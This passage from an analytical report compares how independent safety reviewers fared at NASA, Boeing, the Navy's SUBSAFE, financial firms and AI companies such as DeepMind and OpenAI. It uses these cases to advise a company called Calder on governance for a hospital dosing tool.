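The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that the "programme should not be deciding its own margins".

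After hearing in advance that the board would recommend a new safety centre, NASA began designing an engineering and safety centre before it had any details. It at first built a centre that could review old problems and look for missed warnings, but this was not the authority the board had in mind. Vaughan writes that the board's version was controversial inside NASA because it conflicted with many people's ideas about who should be accountable. She had worked on the board's staff, so her agreement with its findings does not independently confirm them. But NASA's own review of what the findings meant for the whole agency also concluded that its safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence.

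NASA also tried to change its culture, on a tight deadline. It asked for proposals on December 16, 2003, due by January 6, and later allowed ten more days. The winning contractor surveyed employees, and 40% replied. The people most afraid to speak up may well have been among the 60% who did not.

When the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, an independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 pre-flight recommendations, according to BTW Media. A large piece of foam came off the tank again on that flight, and NASA paused to redesign the tank. From 2007, the agency's project rules provided for technical authorities at each centre, funded from outside the projects they judged.

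The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss. But it had lost two vehicles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is

(111/113)^22 ≈ 67%

The clean record is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had already flown 87 safe flights between Challenger and Columbia while the funding problem remained.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

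The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, leaves part of that work to manufacturers. Forecast International says the arrangement, called Organization Designation Authorization, lets a company carry out certain regulatory functions under the agency's supervision. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives check, on the FAA's behalf, that systems and designs meet its requirements.

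Delegating safety review to a company's own employees brings reviewers closer to the work. A representative who works at Boeing can talk to the engineer who designed a system and look at the tests, which an official visiting a few times a year could not easily do. But the representative is also more dependent on Boeing, because Boeing is their employer.

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people, and five months later another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases a failed sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US House Transportation Committee published the findings of its investigation in September 2020. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors the committee identified: production pressure, faulty assumptions about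 design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight.

Boeing wanted to compete with a new Airbus model and to avoid any requirement for pilots to train in simulators. CBS News reported that such a requirement could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. Describing MCAS as a new function would have invited closer scrutiny, and the committee found that Boeing tried to avoid describing it that way.

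According to AirInsight's account of the committee's report, an authorised representative acting for the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the agency, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. This reviewer had some of the important information, whereas NASA's safety staff had often lacked the information they needed about the O-rings.

Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reported the House committee's finding that FAA managers also rejected their own technical experts' conclusions "at the behest of Boeing". Boeing did not pay these experts, but their managers could still overrule them in the company's favour.

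In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the company's authorised representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure" (The New Daily, 2020). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses the survey in its chapter on production. The figure does not show how many representatives gave in to the pressure, and some of those who resisted may have done their job well. But Boeing had a warning, two years before the first crash, that its reviewers' independence was in trouble. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on these employees in June 2019 and March 2020, after both aircraft had crashed (Claims Journal, 2020).

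### Boeing's new reporting lines

A 2020 law required an outside panel to review delegation. The panel included FAA officials and representatives of airlines, unions and other aerospace companies. Its February 2024 report to the FAA drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

By then Boeing had changed who managed its representatives. The panel found that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), the company could still retaliate through representatives' salaries and their furlough ranking, which affects who loses work first in a downturn.

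Employees also doubted that they could report safety problems without retaliation. A reporting system fails if people expect punishment, whether or not Boeing punished anyone. According to Koenig (2024), the panel also found that safety training and procedures changed so often that employees were confused. A company that keeps revising its safety rules to show that it takes safety seriously can make them harder to follow.

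According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, 44 of them for Boeing alone. A year later the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the delegated unit had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, although the representative thought the plane did not meet the standards. Changing the unit's management would not necessarily prevent this, because the alleged pressure came from elsewhere in the company.

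In the same month, the FAA began to let Boeing issue some final airworthiness certificates again, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. If Boeing's representatives were passing aircraft that government inspectors would hold back, a smaller share of aircraft should be rejected in Boeing's weeks. This comparison would be useful evidence only if Boeing could not choose which aircraft to present in which week.

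### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to make sure its submarines stay watertight and can recover from flooding. Until a submarine had a new certificate, the Navy limited how deep it could go and how it could manoeuvre.

NASA (2002) compared the Navy's methods with its own and found that the Navy certifies submarines in two stages. The Navy first certifies a submarine's design and construction, and must then keep that certificate valid through every repair and modification. Staff collect evidence for each step and keep it for the life of the submarine. Calder's monthly model updates would make the second stage harder to copy than the first.

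The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired the way SUBSAFE divides authority:

- The programme manager looks after cost and schedule, but cannot relax a safety requirement alone.
- A technical authority owns the requirements. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who held that role in 2003, described the programme to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.
- A separate compliance organisation verifies that the work meets the requirements. Both it and the technical authority must approve any exception.

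The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the programme began, according to *Reflections on safety*, a 2024 article by a former spacecraft test engineer. The *Scorpion*, lost in 1968, was uncertified, partly because of schedule pressure. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Some of the improvement must be due to better designs and navigation rather than SUBSAFE.

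The certificate also covers only part of what can go wrong. In 2001 the *Greeneville*, whose crew had failed to question their captain, surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine people, but the submarine itself came home intact. Similarly, a certificate for Calder's dosing software would give little assurance that a tired nurse would read the screen correctly.

### Which feature explains the difference

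| | Shuttle programme in 2003 | Boeing's representatives before the MAX crashes | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the requirements | Largely the programme | The FAA | A technical authority outside the programme |
| Who can approve exceptions | Largely the programme | The FAA, whose managers sometimes overruled its experts | The technical authority and the compliance organisation |
| Who funds the reviewers | Largely the programmes they review | Boeing | The Navy, with little exposure to the programme's budget |
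| Main pressure | Space station deadlines and limited money | Competition with Airbus | Getting submarines to sea |

Unlike Boeing, the Navy has no sales targets, and nobody at SUBSAFE had a $400 million incentive to avoid a simulator. This freedom from sales pressure probably helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation. NASA also sold little by 2003, yet it lost *Columbia*. Before *Challenger* the shuttle had depended partly on income from commercial satellite companies, but by the time of *Columbia* the pressure came mainly from the space station and Congress. The loss of the *Scorpion* suggests that military schedules can also defeat a safety programme.

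The difference in technology is a more serious alternative explanation. The Navy knows in detail how water pressure acts on a hull, and it can specify in SUBSAFE's requirements what a sound joint or pipe looks like. The shuttle remained experimental and suffered unexpected damage on every mission, although NASA treated it as routine. A dosing tool built on a large AI model is more like the shuttle than the submarine in this respect. Even a completely independent technical authority at Calder would struggle to write requirements for a model that nobody fully understands, though it could write them for a conventional dose calculator.

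Control over money and exceptions still looks important, because NASA and Boeing both changed their reviewers' reporting lines first, and investigators later found that the reviewers remained vulnerable to pressure through their funding or pay. Calder should decide who funds its reviewers and who can grant exceptions before it decides whom the reviewers report to.

In Naval Reactors, the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, the technical authority is itself responsible for safety and employs people who know the reactors thoroughly, rather than leaving safety to a remote office that checks other people's work. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and the director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast many deadlines. By 2003 the programme had run reactors for 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. Under the 3/n rule, that record rules out an accident rate above about one in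 1,800 reactor-years. People who want safety built into every team could reasonably cite Naval Reactors as an example, if they also accept its separation of technical decisions from cost and schedule.

Independent reviewers can acquire this kind of knowledge, but it is expensive. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks US Air Force launches, had about 2,200 technical staff in 2003, its own laboratories and no responsibility for launch schedules. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for the launches it verified, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups of rockets may have differed in age, design and budget, so the review process may not account for the full gap. Still, the corporation avoided both weaknesses Vaughan found at NASA, because its engineers could do their own analysis and the launch programmes did not control their work.

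### The accidents that did not happen

Accident investigations, like the research on high-reliability organisations, examine cases chosen for their outcome. Suppose nine in ten companies pay their reviewers from the budgets of the people they review. If this made no difference to safety, nine in ten accidents would still happen at such companies, and investigators would keep finding this arrangement.

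The NASA and Boeing cases are better evidence than a count, because investigators could follow particular warnings and see where they stopped. They show that a reviewer can have a formal duty to object but lack the data, money or job security to do it. We cannot tell from these cases how often that leads to an accident, or how many accidents the same reviewers prevented. Vaughan makes this point about the changes after Challenger, whose successes were overlooked once Columbia was lost. NASA did stop flights to fix problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine.

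Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which usually succeeds, and describes her book on it as a "negative case" set against her earlier work on how organisations go wrong (Vaughan, 2024). Like NASA, the agency that employs controllers relies on Congress for money, which suggests that a tight budget alone does not make an organisation unsafe. A hospital choosing between AI suppliers would learn more from several ordinary years of their records, including which product launches reviewers delayed and what happened to those reviewers' pay afterwards, than from one supplier's worst failure.

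## Internal walls in banks, rating agencies and audit firms

Financial firms leave the kind of ordinary records a hospital would want from its AI suppliers. Analysts publish dated stock recommendations, rating agencies publish credit ratings, and a British regulator grades a sample of company audits every year. Laws or regulators also require these firms to keep certain staff and activities apart. The records should therefore show whether separation holds better when outsiders impose it and can measure the result.

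### Analysts and bankers

An investment bank earns fees by selling new shares for companies, and it employs research analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. During the dot-com boom, if an analyst thought a potential client's shares were overpriced, the bankers could press her to change her mind and could influence her bonus. The client's executives were unlikely to hire a bank that had just criticised their company. Regulators also accused some firms of "spinning", which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2003) describes as giving executives shares in popular new issues to win their companies' business.

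Ten large firms settled with US regulators in April 2003, and two more followed in 2004. The terms in the Alabama Securities Commission's *Addendum A* (2003) required the firms to make research and investment banking separate units with "entirely separate reporting lines". The firms also had to separate the two groups physically, according to a summary by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Bankers lost their say over analysts' pay, and a chaperone from the legal or compliance department had to monitor contact between the two sides.

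The settlement still allowed the heads of research and banking to report to the same person, as long as that person had no direct responsibility for banking. Both units also kept the same shareholders, who still wanted banking fees.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules. Optimistic recommendations became less frequent and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common. An earlier version of the study (Wang, Kadan and colleagues) concluded that the rules had "partially achieved their goal" of reducing the influence of conflicts of interest.

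Part of the drop in optimism may come from a change in the rating scale, because many firms replaced five grades with three at about the same time. For example, an analyst might rate 25 of 100 companies "strong buy" and 35 "buy", for 60 positive ratings. If her firm then allows only "buy", "hold" and "sell", she might move 15 of her weaker "buys" to "hold". Her positive ratings would fall to 45 although her opinion of every company is the same. The new scale could also explain the finding that optimistic recommendations became more informative, because the 45 that remain are the ones she liked best.

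GAO reviewed the research and found that most studies associated the settlement and related rules with better analysts' recommendations. Twenty years on, a study of analysts' top picks found an improvement for institutional investors but not for ordinary ones, according to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*.

It is less clear how much damage the bias did. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) found that conflicts had made recommendations too optimistic, especially in the late 1990s, but that investors recognised this and discounted the advice. They could do so because they knew who employed the analyst. A nurse who reads a dose on a screen cannot similarly allow for the effect of Calder's launch schedule.

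### How the settlement ended

In December 2025 the SEC (2025) agreed to end the settlement's remaining terms, and a court approved. Rule 2241, a general rule from 2015, now applies instead. It still bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. The main safeguard lost is the compulsory chaperoning of contact between bankers and analysts. Firms now design their own barriers. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) describes this approach as allowing harmless contact if firms manage the conflicts.

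Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that analysts might become corrupt again. Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body that wrote Rule 2241, answered him in *Time to Move On*. Levitt had cited an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who improperly sought business from a company planning to sell shares in 2014. Cook replied that analysts at several firms bound by the settlement had done the same over the same sale, which he took as evidence that the settlement was obsolete. But FINRA's own rules had not prevented the misconduct either. They only allowed FINRA to punish it afterwards. The episode suggests that analysts will still seek fees despite a wall if their firm stands to gain enough.

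Separation may also have reduced the amount of research. An SEC commissioner quoted by Markets Media said it was no coincidence that Wall Street had produced much less research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. Cook attributes the decline to several factors. But if banking fees had paid for some of the research, separation would have left analysts with less money. Calder's hospital unit could have the same problem if the chatbot business stopped paying for work that no longer benefited it.

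### Moody's after 2000

A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency such as Moody's or S&P to rate them. This gives the agency a reason to please the company, while investors rely on the rating to be strict. US rules now bar staff who sell ratings or negotiate fees from taking part in rating decisions, so an analyst should be able to give a bad rating without knowing or caring what the client pays.

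Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2013), in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, studied a change in the incentives of a whole firm. Moody's was a division of Dun & Bradstreet, a listed business-information company, until Dun & Bradstreet spun it off in October 2000, giving Moody's its own share price. S&P remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill throughout.

Moody's and S&P use equivalent scales of 21 grades, or "notches", numbered from 1 for the safest bonds. For each new corporate bond that both agencies rated, Kedia and colleagues subtracted Moody's number from S&P's. A positive result means Moody's gave the bond the better rating.

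| Period | New bonds | Average difference, in notches |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 1999 | 5,722 | −0.302 |
| 2001 to 2005 | 2,783 | +0.286 |

The change is 0.286 − (−0.302) = 0.588 notches, or 0.851 notches after adjusting for the features of the bonds and their issuers. Comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bonds removes changes that affected both equally, such as an improvement in the economy. S&P's own ratings did not shift significantly, so Moody's went from being the stricter agency to the more lenient one.

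For a typical bond in the sample, an extra 0.588 notches implied about one fewer default per 1,000 bonds over seven years. An investor might never notice an error of that size, but a company issuing a $200 million bond would save about $260,000 a year in interest. The higher ratings did not predict defaults any better. Moody's also became especially generous to the clients who could bring it the most business, which were large issuers of bonds and of structured products (securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages).

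Former Moody's employees described how the pressure affected analysts. Mark Froeba told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that managers gave cooperative analysts better reviews, promotions and bonuses, and that investment banks could ask for a particular "flexible" analyst. Scott McCleskey, a former head of compliance, recalled that a senior manager asked him in front of board members how much revenue compliance had brought in, then answered "Nothing" himself. The chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, said he had seen no particular difference in culture after the listing.

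Many of the US bans on mixing sales and ratings date from after the financial crisis, so the study can't show how well they work. But a ban on analysts attending fee negotiations would not have stopped most of what Froeba described, because an analyst who has never met a salesperson can still work out which ratings please the managers who set her bonus.

The study covers a single event, and Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have affected Moody's more than S&P. The gap was close to zero in 2001 and widened over several years, which would fit a slow change in culture but could also fit some other trend. The spin-off raised no new money and the new chief executive was already a senior manager at Moody's, which rules out two of the obvious alternative explanations. The comparison would also miss any loosening that both agencies shared. That is a real possibility, since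 *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that both later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities.

In a later study, Kedia and colleagues found that Moody's gave more generous ratings to companies in which its own large shareholders had bigger and longer-held stakes. A barrier between sales and rating staff would not remove that influence, because it comes from Moody's owners.

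Moody's ratings became more lenient after the spin-off made it a more independent company, which weakens the case for Calder selling its hospital business. In 2007, Moody's earned about 80% of its revenue from the issuers it rated, compared with 33% for S&P's parent. Pellow, the fictional buyer that sells only dosing tools, would similarly depend on its customers. The comparison is imperfect because a hospital wants a correct dose, unlike an issuer seeking a generous rating.

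### Audit firms in Britain

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. At Britain's four largest audit firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, they work alongside consultants and tax advisers who bring in much more money. After several large companies collapsed in the 2010s, the competition authority recommended separating audit from the rest of each firm. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published principles for the separation in 2020, and the four firms completed it in 2024.

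The current principles, in the FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024), include these conditions:

- An audit board, with a majority of members from outside the firm, oversees the audit practice.
- A committee made up only of those outsiders oversees audit partners' pay and promotion, and pay depends mainly on the quality of audits.
- The audit practice publishes its own profit and loss account and earns at least 75% of its revenue from audit work.
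- The practice and the rest of the firm charge each other market prices, and auditors receive no reward for passing on sales.

The firms remain single partnerships. Auditors and consultants share a brand and computer systems, and staff can move temporarily between the two sides. The firm's senior partner still chooses the head of audit, though the audit board can object or seek that person's removal. The board has also lost some formal power. The 2020 principles, quoted in KPMG's *Operational separation* (2020), allowed it to "require changes" to the audit strategy, but since 2024 it can only "recommend" them.

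Calder's directors might learn most from the trouble the firms had with specialists. An audit of a bank may need experts on tax or on valuing complicated assets, who also work for consulting clients. Firms spent the most time deciding which specialists belonged inside the audit practice and what to charge for the others, according to *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), a paper by CPIA, a British think tank on auditing. At Calder, the specialists would be the engineers who understand the base model. A proper internal price would give the hospital unit a claim on their time, so it would not have to ask the chatbot's managers for favours.

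The four firms' latest inspection results are good. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* reports that, for the second year running, at least 89% of the inspected audits at each firm needed no more than limited improvements. The share was 50% at BDO, a large firm outside the scheme. Across the six largest firms, the share rose from 74% in 2021/22 to 83% in 2025/26.

These figures don't show that separation caused the improvement. The FRC inspected only about 20 audits at each of the four firms. If 18 out of 20 randomly chosen audits are good, the firm's true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The FRC also picks most audits by risk and importance rather than at random, although a sample of lower-risk audits this year did about as well as the others. Forvis Mazars, which is also outside the scheme, improved over the five years too. In the same period, the FRC changed how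 it supervised and punished firms, a new standard for managing quality came in, and the firms spent heavily on their own checks.

CPIA acknowledges that nobody can say how much of the progress is due to separation. It finds that quality is more clearly linked to the new boards than to the ring-fence around the audit business. It also reports that some of the outside board members cautioned against overstating their influence, because the firms' own audit leaders still have most of the responsibility.

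No law requires the four firms to keep their audit practices separate. The government had planned to give a new regulator the power to require it, but dropped the bill in January 2026. The FRC considers all four firms materially compliant. It is now testing a lighter system in which it fully reviews two firms a year and accepts a signed statement from the other two. Separation does not remove the oldest conflict of interest in auditing, which is that the company being audited pays the auditor.

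### Ring-fenced banks

Britain's rules for banks go further and have the force of law. In the 2008 crisis, losses in risky parts of large banks threatened ordinary customers' deposits, and governments had to rescue some of the banks. In 2013 Parliament passed a ring-fencing law for banks with more than £25 billion of retail deposits, which took full effect in January 2019.

A banking group subject to ring-fencing must put its everyday deposits and overdrafts into a separate legal company, which may not do most kinds of investment banking. The company has independent directors. It must deal with the rest of the group on the terms it would give an outsider, and there are limits on how much it can lend to the group. It must also be able to keep serving customers if the rest of the group is in trouble. The parent still owns the company and expects it to make a profit. Five groups now have ring-fenced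 banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

An official review by the Independent Panel on Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading (2022) found that retail banking had become safer, partly because of ring-fencing. It found no evidence that banks were "tunnelling under" the fence, and heard that they had applied the rules cautiously. The panel also credited the Bank of England and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, with diligent oversight. This is the best evidence in finance that an internal boundary can hold, but it covers only three years, and no large British bank failed in that time.

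The panel was less impressed by what the fence protected, because some services the economy can't do without, including parts of corporate and investment banking, sit outside it. The authorities could not let that side of a bank go bankrupt, so the fence alone would not spare taxpayers a bailout. The panel put more weight on newer powers to manage the failure of a whole bank, and expected ring-fencing to matter less over time. It also found that the companies outside the fence were less able to withstand a sudden loss of cash.

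Since then the government has loosened the rules. In 2025 it raised the threshold to £35 billion and exempted some banks that do little trading. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) keeps the fence but proposes letting ring-fenced banks use up to 10% of their risk-weighted assets for activities the rules now forbid. The Treasury thinks this could release up to £80 billion of lending. Ministers also want to move much of the detail from legislation into the regulator's rules, which are easier to change and to waive. According to the Treasury's July 2026 consultation, the regulator plans to remove some of its limits on sharing services across the fence, and the Treasury expects to finalise its own changes in 2027.

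There is a lot of money behind these requests for flexibility. Research that the Treasury cites found that retail deposits cost ring-fenced banks about 0.7 percentage points less than money borrowed from other investors. If deposits replaced such borrowing for the full £80 billion, the saving would be

£80 billion × 0.007 = £560 million a year

Banks and their customers would share the benefit. The government has reasonable grounds for wanting growing businesses to borrow more cheaply, and the allowance is limited. But a company that loses hundreds of millions of pounds a year because of a boundary will always have a reason to lobby for exceptions, even if it obeys every rule.

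### Which ties survived

| | Ties cut | Ties that survived | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment research | Bankers' control over analysts' pay, supervision and drafts | Top executives, shareholders and the bank's interest in fees | Recommendations and later share prices |
| Credit ratings | Sales staff's part in deciding ratings | Issuers' fees, managers' control of bonuses and the agency's share price | Rival ratings of the same bond, and defaults |
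| UK audits | Rewards for selling other services, and lasting subsidies between the two sides | A single partnership, its senior partner and the client's fee | The regulator's inspection grades |
| UK retail banking | A shared legal entity and unrestricted dealings within the group | The parent company and its shareholders | Capital, cash and dealings with the group, mostly through the supervisor |

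Legal force seems to matter less than regular inspection. So far the voluntary separation of audit has held about as well as the statutory ring-fence, and a specialist regulator supervises each. The main advantage of a legal requirement is that it takes longer to undo. The banks needed a court's permission to end chaperoning, and some of the changes to ring-fencing need an act of Parliament.

In all four cases, either the separated units still shared finances at the top of the firm or the customer still paid for the judgement. Moody's is the clearest warning, because its ratings changed when the firm's incentives did. It is also the only case with a precise measurement of bias, which was possible because two agencies had rated thousands of the same bonds.

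### Measuring bias at an AI company

Calder has no legal duty to separate its hospital work, and there is no public measure of bias in its safety judgements. When its reviewer approves a release, no rival reviewer publishes a verdict on the same version of the tool. If her standards slipped by the equivalent of half a notch on a credit rating, the hospital would have no record of past decisions that would show it. Internal auditors could keep such a record, but it would help the hospital only if Calder let outsiders read it.

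A large hospital group could create a measure by copying the Moody's study. Every quarter, it would send the same 400 proposed doses to Calder's reviewers and to pharmacists with no stake in the company. Suppose that in an ordinary quarter Calder's reviewers accept 96% of the doses and the pharmacists accept 95%. In the quarter before a big launch, the figures are 97% and 90%. The change in the gap is

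(97 − 90) − (96 − 95) = 6 percentage points

or 24 doses out of 400, which is more than chance would normally produce. A steady gap might only mean that the two groups have different standards, but a gap that keeps widening before launches would suggest that the deadline was affecting Calder's reviewers. The hospital group would have to mix its test doses into the reviewers's ordinary work, because reviewers who could recognise the test would be strict about those doses and might still be lenient about the rest.

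## Separate units inside AI companies

If Calder separates its most sensitive AI work from the rest of the company, it will be following Google, OpenAI, Uber and General Motors. Those companies sometimes made public promises about money or independence, and we can now see how most of the arrangements turned out.

### DeepMind's talks with Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The founders reportedly sold on condition that Google would keep their technology out of weapons. DeepMind's senior managers later spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure for their more sensitive research, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use, as Singh (2021) notes in *What's going on at Google's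 AI unit called DeepMind?*

Google ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Such a board is independent of DeepMind's researchers but not of Google, from which DeepMind's managers wanted more distance.

The managers had little to bargain with, because Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its staff and computers. If Calder wanted to buy a start-up that made dosing software, its founders could demand a guaranteed testing budget before they signed, but two years after the sale Calder could refuse the same request and still own the company.

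DeepMind has since become more central to Google's business. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit as a senior vice president under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He told staff that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, but that his main focus was delivering the plan for Google's Gemini models, one of which was then months late. Because DeepMind makes the product, it can't easily serve as a careful unit separate from the product team.

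Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left in the same reshuffle to start a company called Discovery Loop. He told The New York Times that the startup might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which is harder at a public company like Google. But Discovery Loop will still be tied to Google, which will invest in it and supply its computing.

Nobody knows whether legal autonomy would have made DeepMind's work safer. It might have let the laboratory refuse the Pentagon contract that many of its staff opposed in 2026, but it might also have left DeepMind short of computing power while Google built the same models elsewhere.

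### DeepMind Health and its reviewers

DeepMind's health business was much closer to what Calder is planning. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to abnormal vital signs or blood results. DeepMind set up the business in 2016 with an unusual safeguard, a panel of outside reviewers who would publish an annual report on it. The panel listed nine members (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017).

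Formally, the panel had stronger powers than the outside assessors who entered OpenAI in 2026. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society praised DeepMind for giving the panel unfettered access and its own budget, and for not binding it with non-disclosure agreements.

The panel's hardest subject was DeepMind's relationship with Google. Britain's privacy regulator found in 2017 that one hospital had illegally transferred millions of patient records to DeepMind, and patients wondered where their data would go next. The reviewers wrote in a report that year that DeepMind did not share its data with Google "as far as we can ascertain", but that the public's suspicion would be difficult to overcome (quoted in Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*, 2017). The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, later said that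 DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had offered assurances about DeepMind's independence from Google and Google's parent, Alphabet (BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says*, 2018).

In June 2018 the panel pressed DeepMind to explain how it meant to make money, and worried that its access to data might "drive monopolistic profits" for Alphabet. King (2018) replied for DeepMind in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

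Five months later, on November 13, DeepMind announced that it was handing the health business to Google so that Streams could reach more hospitals. Research Professional News reported that the panel would close. The Verge (2018) reported that only the commercial side moved, while the pure research teams, such as those working on detecting eye disease and breast cancer, stayed at DeepMind.

According to DOTmed, DeepMind said the panel suited a British business but not a global one. The timing does not show that the panel's criticism led to its closure. The legal scholar Julia Powles called the move an "atrocious breach of trust" because DeepMind had said it would never connect Streams with Google. Sam Smith of the campaign group MedConfidential pointed out that although DeepMind had insisted it would not give the data to Google, this did not stop Alphabet from giving Google the whole business.

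Huppert was calmer. According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, he told reporters that the data remained under the hospitals' strict control and that he was confident Google would handle it judiciously. If he was right, the protection that lasted was the control that the hospitals, as customers, had over the data.

The reviewers could criticise DeepMind freely while the panel existed, but they had no right to continue and no say over who owned the business. Calder's hospital should therefore not rely on a panel that Calder can close. Its contract could allow the hospital to leave, take its data and charge Calder for the cost of switching if Calder moves the dosing unit or dismisses the reviewers.

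### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would study how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and AI researchers need it for most of their work.

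Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

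Four people who worked on or closely with the team later told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker that it got only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to an article that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money. The article also says that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing and said the commitment had never been realistic.

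These percentages have different bases. OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the 1% to 2% refers to all the compute the company had. If that total had tripled since July 2023, 2% of it would equal 6% of the original amount, still less than a third of the pledge.

The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team which of several readings was correct:

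| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% a year until the middle of 2026 without clearly breaking its promise, but the team lasted ten months.

The team also lost its most powerful supporter, Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over compute, and most of the sources thought the shortage got worse from then on. One disagreed and said the team had been short from the beginning, which would mean that even a co-founder with a seat on the board had not been able to secure the promised share.

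Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure became public, and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold their work into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Leike by calling for "harmony of safety and capabilities". OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation took that approach further.

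Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom probably felt badly treated, and some of The New Yorker's sources may also have been Kahn's. But the two accounts agree on the main point, and Leike said publicly that his team had struggled for compute. The team published research in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, though a source told Kahn that its more ambitious ideas stalled.

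OpenAI benefited from the announcement whether or not it delivered the compute. Leike told The New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". Calder could benefit in the same way by promising its hospital unit "a fifth of our testing capacity". An enforceable promise would have to be much more specific. It might give the unit 2,500 hours of pharmacists' time for every release, with the money in an account that only the unit's head can draw on. Calder would also need the hospital's consent to reduce this commitment.

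### Uber's test cars

Superalignment did research, so not getting compute did not directly put the public at risk. Self-driving cars are more like the dosing tool, because a mistake can kill someone within seconds. Several companies have developed self-driving cars in separate units.

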